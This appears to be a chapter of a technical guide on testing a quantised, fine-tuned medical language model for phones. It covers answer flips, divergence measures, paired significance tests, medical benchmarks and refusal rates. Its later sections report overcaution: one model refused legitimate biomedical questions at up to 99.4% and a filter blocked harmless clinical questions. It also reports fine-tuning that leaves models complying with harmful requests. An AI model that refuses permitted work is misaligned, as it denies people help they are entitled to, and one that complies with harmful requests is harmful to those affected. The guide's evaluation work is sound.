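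In the study that introduced flips, Dutta and colleagues compared chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters with versions quantised with six schemes, on seven tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within a percentage point of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. With 4-bit AWQ, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 0.6 points on MMLU and flipped 7.5% of its answers. Only GPTQ at 8 bits kept flips below 1.5% on every task. These counts leave out changes from one wrong option to another. Including them would have made the MMLU figures about 43% higher.

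Gains nearly match losses, even though a wrong answer that changes at random on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, and rounding errors can easily swap the two choices when it is small, so wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, the model lost about 32 of its 632 right answers. About 49 of its 368 wrong answers changed, and half of those became right, so the net loss was only 8.

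To find out whether flips matter in conversation, Dutta and colleagues also gave the models 80 two-turn tasks and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. The largest Llama model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 in one 4-bit version, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring. This is weak evidence that flips make small models worse at conversation.

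### Total variation and KL divergence

Flips register only the changes that affect an answer's mark. A finer comparison uses the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is the compressed model's, then

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Total variation is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the ratios between the probabilities and has no upper limit. Both are zero when the models agree exactly.

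For instance, after the words "You should", the original model might give 0.50 to "rest", 0.40 to "see" and 0.10 to everything else. If the compressed model gives 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, the total variation is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08 and the KL divergence is 0.014. The most probable token has changed from "rest" to "see".

These measures can reveal changes that scores and flips miss. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared llama.cpp formats on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a reading test, the two smallest models answered "True" to every question at every precision, so they had no flips and a constant score of 62.2%. On MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored almost the same in Q4_K as in Q4_0, an older 4-bit format of similar size, but total variation was 0.055 for Q4_K and 0.221 for Q4_0.

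In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how total variation relates to changed token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where their most probable next tokens differed. The share of changed tokens closely followed the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. For 95% of the copies, the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means roughly 4% of token choices have changed.

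KL divergence is harder to convert into changed tokens, because it grows roughly with the square of a small shift. Doubling the shift in the example, to 0.34 for "rest" and 0.56 for "see", doubles the total variation to 0.16 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.058. The average over a text therefore depends on how concentrated the shifts are:

| Shifts in a text of 100 tokens | Average KL divergence | Average total variation |
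|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens shift by 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 25 tokens shift by 0.16, the rest not at all | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The KL figures are nearly equal, but the second text has half the total variation and probably about half as many changed tokens. Solutions to arithmetic problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are almost certain and most of the shift occurs in a few tokens. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When the copies shared the same original model and text, the figure for KL divergence was only 0.2%.

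A developer can therefore use KL divergence to compare Q4_K_M with IQ3_M on one set of medical questions, but should not compare the result with a figure someone else measured on Wikipedia. Felicio did not test adapters or fine-tuned models in general and warns against assuming that the ratio holds for them. Counting the changed tokens directly takes no more computation than calculating KL divergence.

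A changed token can leave an answer's meaning intact, as when "physician" replaces "doctor", or reverse it, as when "do not" loses its "not". Felicio gives an example from Gemma 3 4B in which two methods of deleting weights changed nearly the same share of tokens. But on arithmetic problems, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) found the same limitation in 28 GGUF files of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the 17 files closest to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips and 0.00 with the overall score. It can therefore be used to identify a badly damaged file, but not to choose the best of several good ones. Nikolić and colleagues are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes its own compressed models and so has an interest in how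 people rank them, but Felicio's example supports their conclusion.

### Four versions to locate a loss

If the shipped file does badly, the cause could be the training, the merge or the final compression. To tell them apart, the developer needs answers to the same questions from four versions of the model:

1. the base model in 16 bits
2. the adapter on the NF4 base used in training
3. the merged 16-bit model
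4. the shipped file

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Possible causes of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and adapter on NF4 | The effect of fine-tuning, combined with NF4's rounding errors | Poor training data or settings, or rounding losses larger than the gain from training |
| Adapter on NF4 and merged model | The effect of moving the adapter to 16-bit weights | An adapter that relied on NF4's errors, or a faulty merge |
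| Merged model and shipped file | The effect of the final quantisation and export | Too few bits, unsuitable sample text for quantisation, or a wrong chat template |
| Base model and shipped file | The net gain or loss from the whole process | Any of the above |

De Jesus and Nunes's Tetun results show why the intermediate versions matter. Their adapter on NF4 scored below the 16-bit base model, so a developer who compared only those two would have concluded that training had failed, although the merged model beat both. When the second version scores lower than expected, the NF4 base without its adapter is a useful fifth version to test. In their case, rounding had reduced the number of correct answers by 22, and training had then raised it by 17.

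Fine-tuning is supposed to change answers, so many flips between the base model and the adapter version are not a concern if most go from wrong to right. But every flip between the merged model and the shipped file is unintended.

All four versions need the same questions, prompts, chat template and marking rules. The models should always choose the most probable token, so that random sampling does not add flips. Marking rules can matter more than compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* describes a case where a different rule for finding the final answer in a model's text raised its arithmetic score from 23.2% to 56.6% with the same text.

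A mismatch of this kind may have affected the results of Rababah and colleagues. On a science test, their 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 74.1% to 62.8% when stored in 8 bits, while Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 59.4% to 69.9%. Rounding to 8 bits alters a model too little to explain either change, so they probably ran the originals in a different set-up. A change of software can flip some answers by itself. The developer can avoid this problem in the last step by also exporting the merged model as a 16-bit GGUF file and running both files in llama.cpp.

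### A paired test on 1,000 questions

In the opening example, 60 answers went from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The next question is how far chance could have shifted that figure. With b losses and c gains among n questions, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(115 − 0.025) / 1,000 = 0.0107,

or 1.07 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.5, from −2.6 to +1.6 points.

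The formula uses only the flips because questions with an unchanged result don't show which model is better. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a much wider interval, from −4.5 to +3.5 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, warn that this common mistake can hide real losses.

They recommend a version of McNemar's test, a 1947 method for paired results. If compression has no overall effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. With 115 flips, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 55 would then happen about 70% of the time, so the test finds no evidence of a difference. But the interval still includes a loss of 2 percentage points, or 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

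"No significant difference" is the wrong standard for passing a compressed model, because the easiest way to meet it is to ask fewer questions. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions, and 8 answers go from right to wrong while 3 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points, but the result is not significant, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. In a very large test, a significant loss can be too small to matter. With 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. A user might gladly accept that loss for the memory saved.

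Most published comparisons are too small to show whether compression changed a model's performance. In about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out a change of 2 points. The study also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and in no case had the researchers stated beforehand what size of difference they would consider negligible.

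### Setting a tolerated loss

A better rule starts with the largest loss the developer would accept. If that is 2 points, the shipped file passes only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above −2. The file in the example fails because the lower end of its interval is −2.6.

The number of questions needed depends on the share of answers that flip, d, and the tolerated loss, m. If the true change is zero, a test with an 80% chance of passing needs about

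n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / m²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, known as the test's power. With d = 0.115 and m = 0.02, the answer is about 2,250.

| Share of answers that flip | Tolerated loss of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 11.5% | 9,000 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,740 |

Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the number of questions. The test also needs more questions if the compressed model really is slightly worse. If the true loss is half a point, it is only 1.5 points below the 2-point limit, and the test needs about 4,000 questions. A pilot run of a few hundred questions gives a rough value for d. In Dutta and colleagues' 4-bit tests, the two smallest models flipped between 7.5% and 10.9% of their answers on MMLU, so 11.5% is a cautious but realistic value for a small model.

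*Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a more lenient 5% error rate on each side, which would reduce 2,250 to about 1,780. It applies its formula to a stricter claim, that the compressed model is neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. For that claim, the formula gives a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%. A developer who only needs to rule out a loss larger than the margin can still use the formula.

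The developer has to choose the tolerated loss, and justify it, before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who saw an interval from −2.6 to +1.6 could set the limit at 3 points just to make the model pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows a loss of 3 points, about 16 of its 542 programming tasks, because the tested models gained at least 5.2 points when they grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. After a correction for testing several sizes, Q4_K_M clearly passed at 3 billion parameters and narrowly missed the usual threshold at 1.5 and 7 billion.

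For the medical model, one sensible way to judge the loss from compression is to compare it with the gain from fine-tuning. If training added 6 points, a loss of 2 would erase a third of that gain. An overall limit is not enough, because better answers about minor ailments could offset missed emergencies in the average. Questions about danger signs need their own, stricter limit and a large enough sample. Even if none of 300 such answers goes from right to wrong, the true rate of these changes could still be as high as 1%.

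### Harmless flips and how clinicians can grade them

Kübler and colleagues object to treating flips as damage in themselves. They compared several 8-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the original on about 25,000 questions. One version flipped 8.7% of the answers without losing accuracy. Another, which used 8-bit numbers for attention and its cache, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance could explain. The two flip rates were nearly the same, and the difference showed only in the balance between answers that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed.

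This is a good reason not to reject a file for its flip rate alone. But a medical model can become more dangerous even when its flips balance, if it gets more trivia right and more drug doses wrong. Scoring against an answer key would miss this because it gives every mistake the same weight, so clinicians should read the answers that changed.

The example has 115 flips, few enough to grade them all. With thousands, a random sample from each direction would suffice. For each flipped question, a clinician sees both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and rates the harm that could follow if a patient acted on each answer. Three grades are enough: no harm, minor harm such as needless worry or a short delay, and serious harm. Two clinicians should grade independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. At two minutes per answer, 115 pairs would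 take each of the two clinicians nearly eight hours.

If reviewers find 6 seriously harmful answers from the compressed model and 5 from the original, the flips have made little difference to safety. If they find 12 and 2, that would be a reason to reject the file or use more bits, even though accuracy fell by only half a point.

The sample should also include some questions whose marks did not change, because two answers can have the same correct option but different written advice. For instance, only one might cover when the patient should seek urgent care.

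## Testing medical accuracy, emergency advice and refusals

Medical knowledge, emergency advice and refusals need separate tests. A Q4_K_M file could match the 16-bit model on a thousand exam questions and still give worse advice about chest pain, or comply with harmful requests that the 16-bit model refused.

In September 2026, Twagirayezu and Mitra published a study that measured medical accuracy, emergency advice and refusals. Their models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the medical model for the phone. Several of the findings they report as percentages look different in the underlying scores.

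### Five models on five medical tests

Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are general chat models. BioMistral-7B and Meditron-7B are general models that their makers trained further on medical texts, but not to follow instructions. Med42-8B is a chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Twagirayezu and Mitra quantised each to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, using one scale for every 128 weights, and tested all three versions on up to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions):

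- MedQA has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam.
- MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects, of which the study used 1,000.
- Med-HALT tests whether a model can recognise made-up medical answers. Half of the 1,000 answers in the study were correct.
- HealthBench needs written answers. The study used 150 conversations from its hardest part, including 19 emergencies. BioMistral and Meditron did not take this test, because their replies in conversation were malformed.
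- MedSafetyBench has harmful medical requests that a model should refuse. The study used 450, spread evenly over nine principles of medical ethics.

Each cell gives the 16-bit score and then the 4-bit score, in per cent.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Med-HALT | HealthBench | HealthBench emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 → 53.1 | 17.8 → 15.8 | 52.9 → 52.0 | 49.4 → 38.0 | 47.1 → 45.8 |
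| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 → 58.9 | 29.7 → 29.2 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 28.9 → 21.2 |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.0 → 41.3 | 21.3 → 17.1 | 51.5 → 51.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7 → 27.7 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 50.0 → 50.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Med42-8B | 61.0 → 56.9 | 27.2 → 26.0 | 65.9 → 63.4 | 30.0 → 32.8 | 30.2 → 29.7 |

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 0.4 points on the three tests with fixed answers, but Qwen's score on emergencies fell by 9.4%, from 28.9 to 26.2. Twagirayezu and Mitra include this drop in their results, yet they call 8-bit GPTQ "universally safe" and give its largest loss as 1.9%.

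The paper reports each loss as a percentage of the 16-bit score, so the same drop in points looks larger when that score is low. BioMistral's 19.7% loss on MedMCQA, the study's most prominent figure, is a drop of 4.2 points. Med42 dropped almost as much on MedQA, 4.1 points, but the paper reports a 6.8% loss because Med42's 16-bit score was much higher.

### Scores at or below guessing

Someone who guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right. Llama's 17.8% on MedMCQA is more than five standard errors below that, so lack of knowledge cannot explain it. Something must have pushed its answers towards wrong options, unless the scoring program failed to read some of them. BioMistral also started below 25%, so its fall to 17.1% is a poor measure of how much medical knowledge it lost.

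Meditron scored 27.7% on MedQA and 50.0% on Med-HALT at all three precisions, as it would if it gave the same answer to every question. Yet it beat every other model on MedMCQA by a wide margin, possibly because it nearly always chose one letter and that letter was often correct in the MedMCQA sample.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters and showed that small models have strong preferences for an option based on its position. The smallest model scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always the first of two options and 0.5% when it was always the second. Storing the weights in NF4 made five of the models choose the first option more often and three choose it less often. A compressed model can therefore gain or lose exam points without any change in its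 stored knowledge.

Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that 4-bit compression harms broad knowledge more than diagnostic reasoning and leaves the detection of made-up answers almost intact. The comparison between knowledge and reasoning is weak because it depends on MedMCQA. On Med-HALT, Llama, BioMistral and Meditron all scored close to the 50% that guessing gives, so their scores had little room to fall. Med42, the best model on that test, lost 2.5 points.

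The MedQA results are more credible, at least for the models that scored well above 25%. Llama, Qwen and BioMistral barely changed, while Med42 answered about 52 fewer of the 1,273 questions correctly. That drop is probably real, and Med42 is a medically trained chat model, the kind most like the one for the phone.

### Emergency cases and models that grade themselves

Qwen's emergency score fell by 7.7 points, a relative drop of 26.8%, although its overall HealthBench score barely changed. If the drop is real, the overall score hides a dangerous change. But the emergency score is based on only 19 cases, worth 5.3 points each, so losing full marks on about one and a half cases could account for the drop. The 95% interval for the 16-bit score alone runs from 9% to 49%. Twagirayezu and Mitra call the result a preliminary signal.

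The hard subset of HealthBench had 66 usable emergencies, but the study dropped any with more than ten marking criteria, which probably removed many of the more complicated cases.

Each model also marked its own answers, by replying yes or no to each criterion that physicians had written. Compression to 4 bits could therefore have changed the answers, the marking, or both. Med42's score rose by 2.8 points at 4 bits, which Twagirayezu and Mitra attribute to self-marking. Self-marking could also have affected Llama's loss of 11.4 points, the largest in the table. Having one fixed grader mark the answers from before and after compression would show whether the answers themselves became worse.

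Emergencies are still worth testing separately. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite CSEDB, a benchmark of 2,069 questions developed with 32 specialist physicians, on which six uncompressed models did 13.3% worse in high-risk situations than in ordinary ones. This leaves less margin for further losses from compression in the cases that matter most.

### Two attempts at repair

Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits in two ways. They repeated the GPTQ quantisation with 128 MedQA training questions as sample text instead of Wikipedia passages. Separately, they trained rank-16 QLoRA adapters on the 4-bit models for three epochs, using 1,000 MedQA questions. Some figures below come from the paper's percentages, so they could be off by 0.1.

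| Model | MedQA, 4-bit | MedQA, medical sample text | MedQA, QLoRA | MedMCQA, 4-bit | MedMCQA, medical sample text | MedMCQA, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 26.9% | 50.8% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 59.4% | 53.9% | 29.2% | 30.6% | 35.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.3% | 39.1% | 31.2% | 17.1% | 23.5% | 30.5% |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
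| Med42-8B | 56.9% | 26.6% | 45.2% | 26.0% | 56.1% | 27.5% |

QLoRA raised the MedMCQA score and lowered the MedQA score in four of the five models. The paper reports the same trade-off for the medical sample text, but its figures show this pattern clearly only in BioMistral and Med42. With that text, Llama's scores fell on both exams, and Qwen's rose slightly on both.

Training on MedQA questions made four models worse at MedQA and better at another exam, which suggests that the scores didn't measure only medical knowledge. With medical sample text, Med42 ended up at 26.6% and 56.1% on the two exams, close to Meditron's 27.7% and 59.0%. The repair may have left Med42 choosing one letter most of the time. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether that happened.

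This is weak evidence that medical sample text or QLoRA harms medical knowledge. But a developer who looked only at MedMCQA would have concluded that the sample text more than doubled Med42's accuracy. Twagirayezu and Mitra also did not test emergencies or refusals after either repair.

### Why MedPsy lost so little

MedPsy-4B's average score fell by less than one point in Q4_K_M, although it lost more on some individual tests. Much of the difference between this result and the losses of 19.7% and 26.8% comes from units and averaging. Averaging Twagirayezu and Mitra's 4-bit results in the same way, over five models and the three tests with fixed answers, gives a loss of 1.0 point, or 0.9 on MedQA alone.

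The rounding methods differ too. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits for most weights than this GPTQ setting and gives the sensitive matrices extra precision.

MedPsy also reasons at length before it answers, whereas Twagirayezu and Mitra describe no reasoning step for the exams. If a model has to pick a letter immediately, a small shift in probability can change its answer. Reasoning may make the model less sensitive to such shifts, because the final letter follows from several sentences that already support it. Reasoning also makes answer extraction more important, since the scoring program has to find the chosen option in a long text. Vitabile and colleagues trained their model on exam questions, so it probably gives its final answer in a regular format more often than BioMistral or Meditron, which had no instruction training.

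Larger models offer a further comparison. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, tested 12 models on eight datasets. Besides exam questions, the tasks included finding drug and disease names in text, identifying relations between them and sorting papers by topic. Their 4-bit format was NF4 with double quantisation, the one QLoRA uses. These are their scores on a version of MedQA with five options:

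| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4 | 64.8% | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-65B | 44.1% | 44.5% | 41.6% |

The 4-bit losses range from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Zhan and colleagues report that results at different precisions largely overlap for Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This suggests that small size alone does not make 4-bit compression severely damaging.

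Llama's drop of 17.7 points at 8 bits is a clear exception. Its 8-bit version also lost 6.6 to 10.7 points on five of the other seven datasets and scored below the 4-bit version on all five. Zhan and colleagues used the default 8-bit setting of bitsandbytes, a library for loading compressed models. According to Abbas and colleagues, this setting rounds the numbers passing through the model as well as its weights. In their tests, changing which questions the program processed together altered up to 6.4% of 8-bit answers but at most 0.6% of 16-bit answers. That does not fully explain Llama's drop, but it shows that "8-bit" covers methods with very different risks. Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that quantisation preserves performance is fair for most of their 4-bit results but wrong for Llama at 8 bits.

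### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Chat models learn late in training to refuse harmful requests. A medical fine-tuning set usually contains only questions with full answers, so it trains the model to answer every time. This can make refusals rarer even if none of the examples are harmful.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They applied four compression methods, some of which include fine-tuning, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. The original Llama complied with 0.3% and Gemma with 9.2%. After QLoRA training on harmless conversations, the figures at 4 bits were 42.3% and 39.4%. Llama's rates show how much of the increase came with fewer bits:

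| Bits per weight | AWQ, without fine-tuning | Training of all weights with simulated rounding | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Fine-tuning is more likely the cause of the loss of safety that Chen and colleagues attribute to QLoRA, which they treat as a quantisation method and rank as the most damaging. Nearly all of that loss was already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are small, and going to 4 bits added only 0.6 points. A 16-bit LoRA run on the same conversations would have tested this directly, but their main results don't include one. The paper also describes the harmless data as ten conversations in one place and names a far larger collection in another, so the amount of training that caused the damage is unclear.

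Newer medical results support this explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33 to 38% of harmful requests on three tests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 1,100 high-risk medical requests. At 16 bits, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. The rate was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical version of the model, and 4.8% for another medical version.

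Medical training need not destroy refusals, although a single test may not show whether it has. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall gain in safety from medical training. But UltraMedical, which did so badly in the tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, was consistently safer than its counterparts in this comparison. Li, Sun and colleagues used requests about medical knowledge, while the 2026 study used instructions to a care robot.

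The training text seems to affect safety more than the act of training does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models trained on their own answers became slightly safer after one epoch and were only slightly less safe than the originals after more training. Ordinary training data reduced safety much more. The medical model's developer could therefore keep reference answers close to the base model's own style and add refusals and emergency referrals to the training file. The study repeated each run with five random seeds, which helps because a single run can be unusually safe or unsafe by chance.

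Chen and colleagues' repair method, Q-resafe, uses the original 16-bit model as a teacher. The original and compressed models each answer the same prompts, and the method trains the compressed model to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that most affect safety. This reduced the 4-bit Llama model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 1.8%. For the medical model, the teacher should be the chat model from before fine-tuning, because the merged model may already have lost the refusals. The main results do not cover over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, so a developer would have to test for it separately.

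### How quantisation changes refusals

Quantisation without further training can also change refusals, but in less predictable ways. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave 1,067 difficult questions to two models compressed with several methods. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 92% of the time. These are the shares of answers it judged safe:

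| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unquantised, was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists also read answers from four Llama versions. They judged 7.4% of answers unsafe at 16 bits and 7.8% with QUIK at 4 bits. With QuIP# at 2 bits, they judged 13.5% unsafe and another 6.3% gibberish or repetition.

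Kharinaev and colleagues also found that multiple-choice safety questions are a poor substitute for testing a model with real requests. Llama and a version altered to remove its refusals both averaged 73.9% on such questions, but human graders judged 37.0% of the altered model's written answers unsafe.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantization formats across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Q4_K_M, the most relevant format for the phone, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, whereas AWQ changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51. In several of the worst cases, ordinary measures of text quality stayed the same or improved. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after other safety checks.

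Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a similar pattern in chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Some 4-bit builds made Qwen2.5-3B less safe in one test and Llama-3.2-3B more reluctant in another. Llama also refused harmless requests more often. Q4_K_M caused neither shift, but another format with the same number of bits changed Qwen. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so Kaya attributed the shifts to the particular pattern of rounding errors.

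Based on these two studies, Q4_K_M is a reasonable choice for the medical model, and its risks may be lower than the losses in GPTQ studies suggest. Neither study tested a file made after merging a medical adapter.

Compressing the attention cache is a separate change that needs its own test. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for six models with an 8-bit cache, which would save about half a gigabyte on the phone. Refusal rates fell by less than two percentage points, but the models answered between 0.9% and 10% of the requests they had previously refused.

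### Counting refusals

At 16 bits, the five models Twagirayezu and Mitra tested refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the harmful requests. The choice of model affected refusals far more than the number of bits. At 4 bits, Qwen's rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals among 450 requests. Meditron's fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, or 13 fewer, and Llama's rose slightly. Qwen apparently complied with more than three in five harmful requests even before compression, which is a bigger problem than the later drop in refusals.

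A program counted the refusals by looking for typical phrases. If compression changes how a model words its refusals, the program can record a drop in refusals that did not happen. Suppose Qwen refused 46.6% of requests at both precisions, but the program detected 80% of the 16-bit refusals and only 66% of the 4-bit ones. The measured rates would be 37.3% and 30.8%, almost exactly those in the study.

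Abbas and colleagues tested this problem with 90 replies to harmful requests that two people had labelled. A common list of phrases found only a third of the refusals. It missed some because the model used a curly apostrophe where the list had a straight one, and others because the refusal came too late in the reply. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, but the list found only 60% of the other refusals. With a corrected list, the refusal rate across eight models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After the researchers adjusted for the human labels, the estimated fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

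Measuring over-refusal also requires human labels or a good grader, and averages can hide changes in individual models. In the same study, the eight models together refused 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

Over-refusal can be a serious fault for medical users, because a phone assistant that declined to discuss an accidental overdose could delay treatment. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model refused legitimate questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%.

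These tests are still necessary when a filter is added. Li, Sun and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a separate 1-billion-parameter model that screens requests, blocked 98.6% of their harmful requests but also 7.4% of harmless clinical questions. It also replaced useful warnings and referrals with bare refusals, and Llama's score for safe and helpful replies to the high-risk requests fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. At about 5 bits per weight, the filter would take up roughly 0.6 GB, twice the memory left over in the earlier phone estimate.

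### What zero failures can prove

A test of emergencies should find few failures or none, so the developer needs to know what a clean result rules out. If the model misses a share p of emergencies and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, this gives a limit of 0.99%. A model that misses 1% of emergencies would pass a 300-case test without a miss about one time in twenty. For the 19 emergencies in Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, the limit is 14.6%, so even a model that had caught all 19 might still miss one emergency in seven.

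| Cases without a miss | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limits. One miss in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the developer would need roughly 475 cases with only that one miss.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Three hundred versions of the same 30 stories provide much less evidence than 300 separate stories, because a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. The limit is also higher for each type of emergency than for the whole test. If the test has 75 cases each of severe bleeding, seizures, loss of consciousness and severe difficulty breathing, and the model misses none, its miss rate for each type could still be as high as 3.9%.

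### A test plan for the medical model

The test should use messages like the ones patients will type on the phone, including spelling mistakes, missing details and follow-up questions. The model should write full answers with the same chat template and length limit as the app. Multiple-choice exam questions are still a quick way to detect a broken model file, provided the developer shuffles the options and checks how often the model chooses each letter.

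One way to divide the cases by risk is to use the four levels of response that Okenla and colleagues defined for their maternal-health assistant. The other groups are harmful requests and harmless requests that sound similar, such as a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

| Group | Cases | What counts as a failure | Example of a pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 300 | The answer does not direct the person to immediate care, or it reassures them | No failures |
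| Warning signs | 300 | The answer does not recommend prompt assessment | At most 3 failures, for a true rate of no more than about 2.6% |
| Routine and unclear questions | 1,000 | The answer is wrong, guesses at missing facts or sends the person to emergency care needlessly | A loss of more than 3 points ruled out |
| Harmful requests | 450 | The answer gives any harmful help | A loss of more than 5 points ruled out |
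| Harmless requests that sound risky | 450 | The model refuses or avoids the question | A loss of more than 5 points ruled out |

The test includes routine questions and harmless requests so that a model can't pass by sending everyone to hospital or refusing everything. Clinicians should adjust the limits before anyone sees the results. The 450 harmful requests are enough to rule out a drop of about 4 percentage points in the refusal rate if 10% of the answers change and the true rate stays the same. Ruling out a drop of 2 points would take nearly 2,000 requests. The developer also needs to set a maximum rate of harmful answers, because a small drop doesn't show that the model is safe if the original was already unsafe.

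The developer should run all groups on the original chat model, the merged 16-bit model and the shipped file. The developer should judge the shipped file's refusals against those of the original chat model, because fine-tuning can remove most refusals, and a shipped file that has lost them can still match the merged model perfectly.

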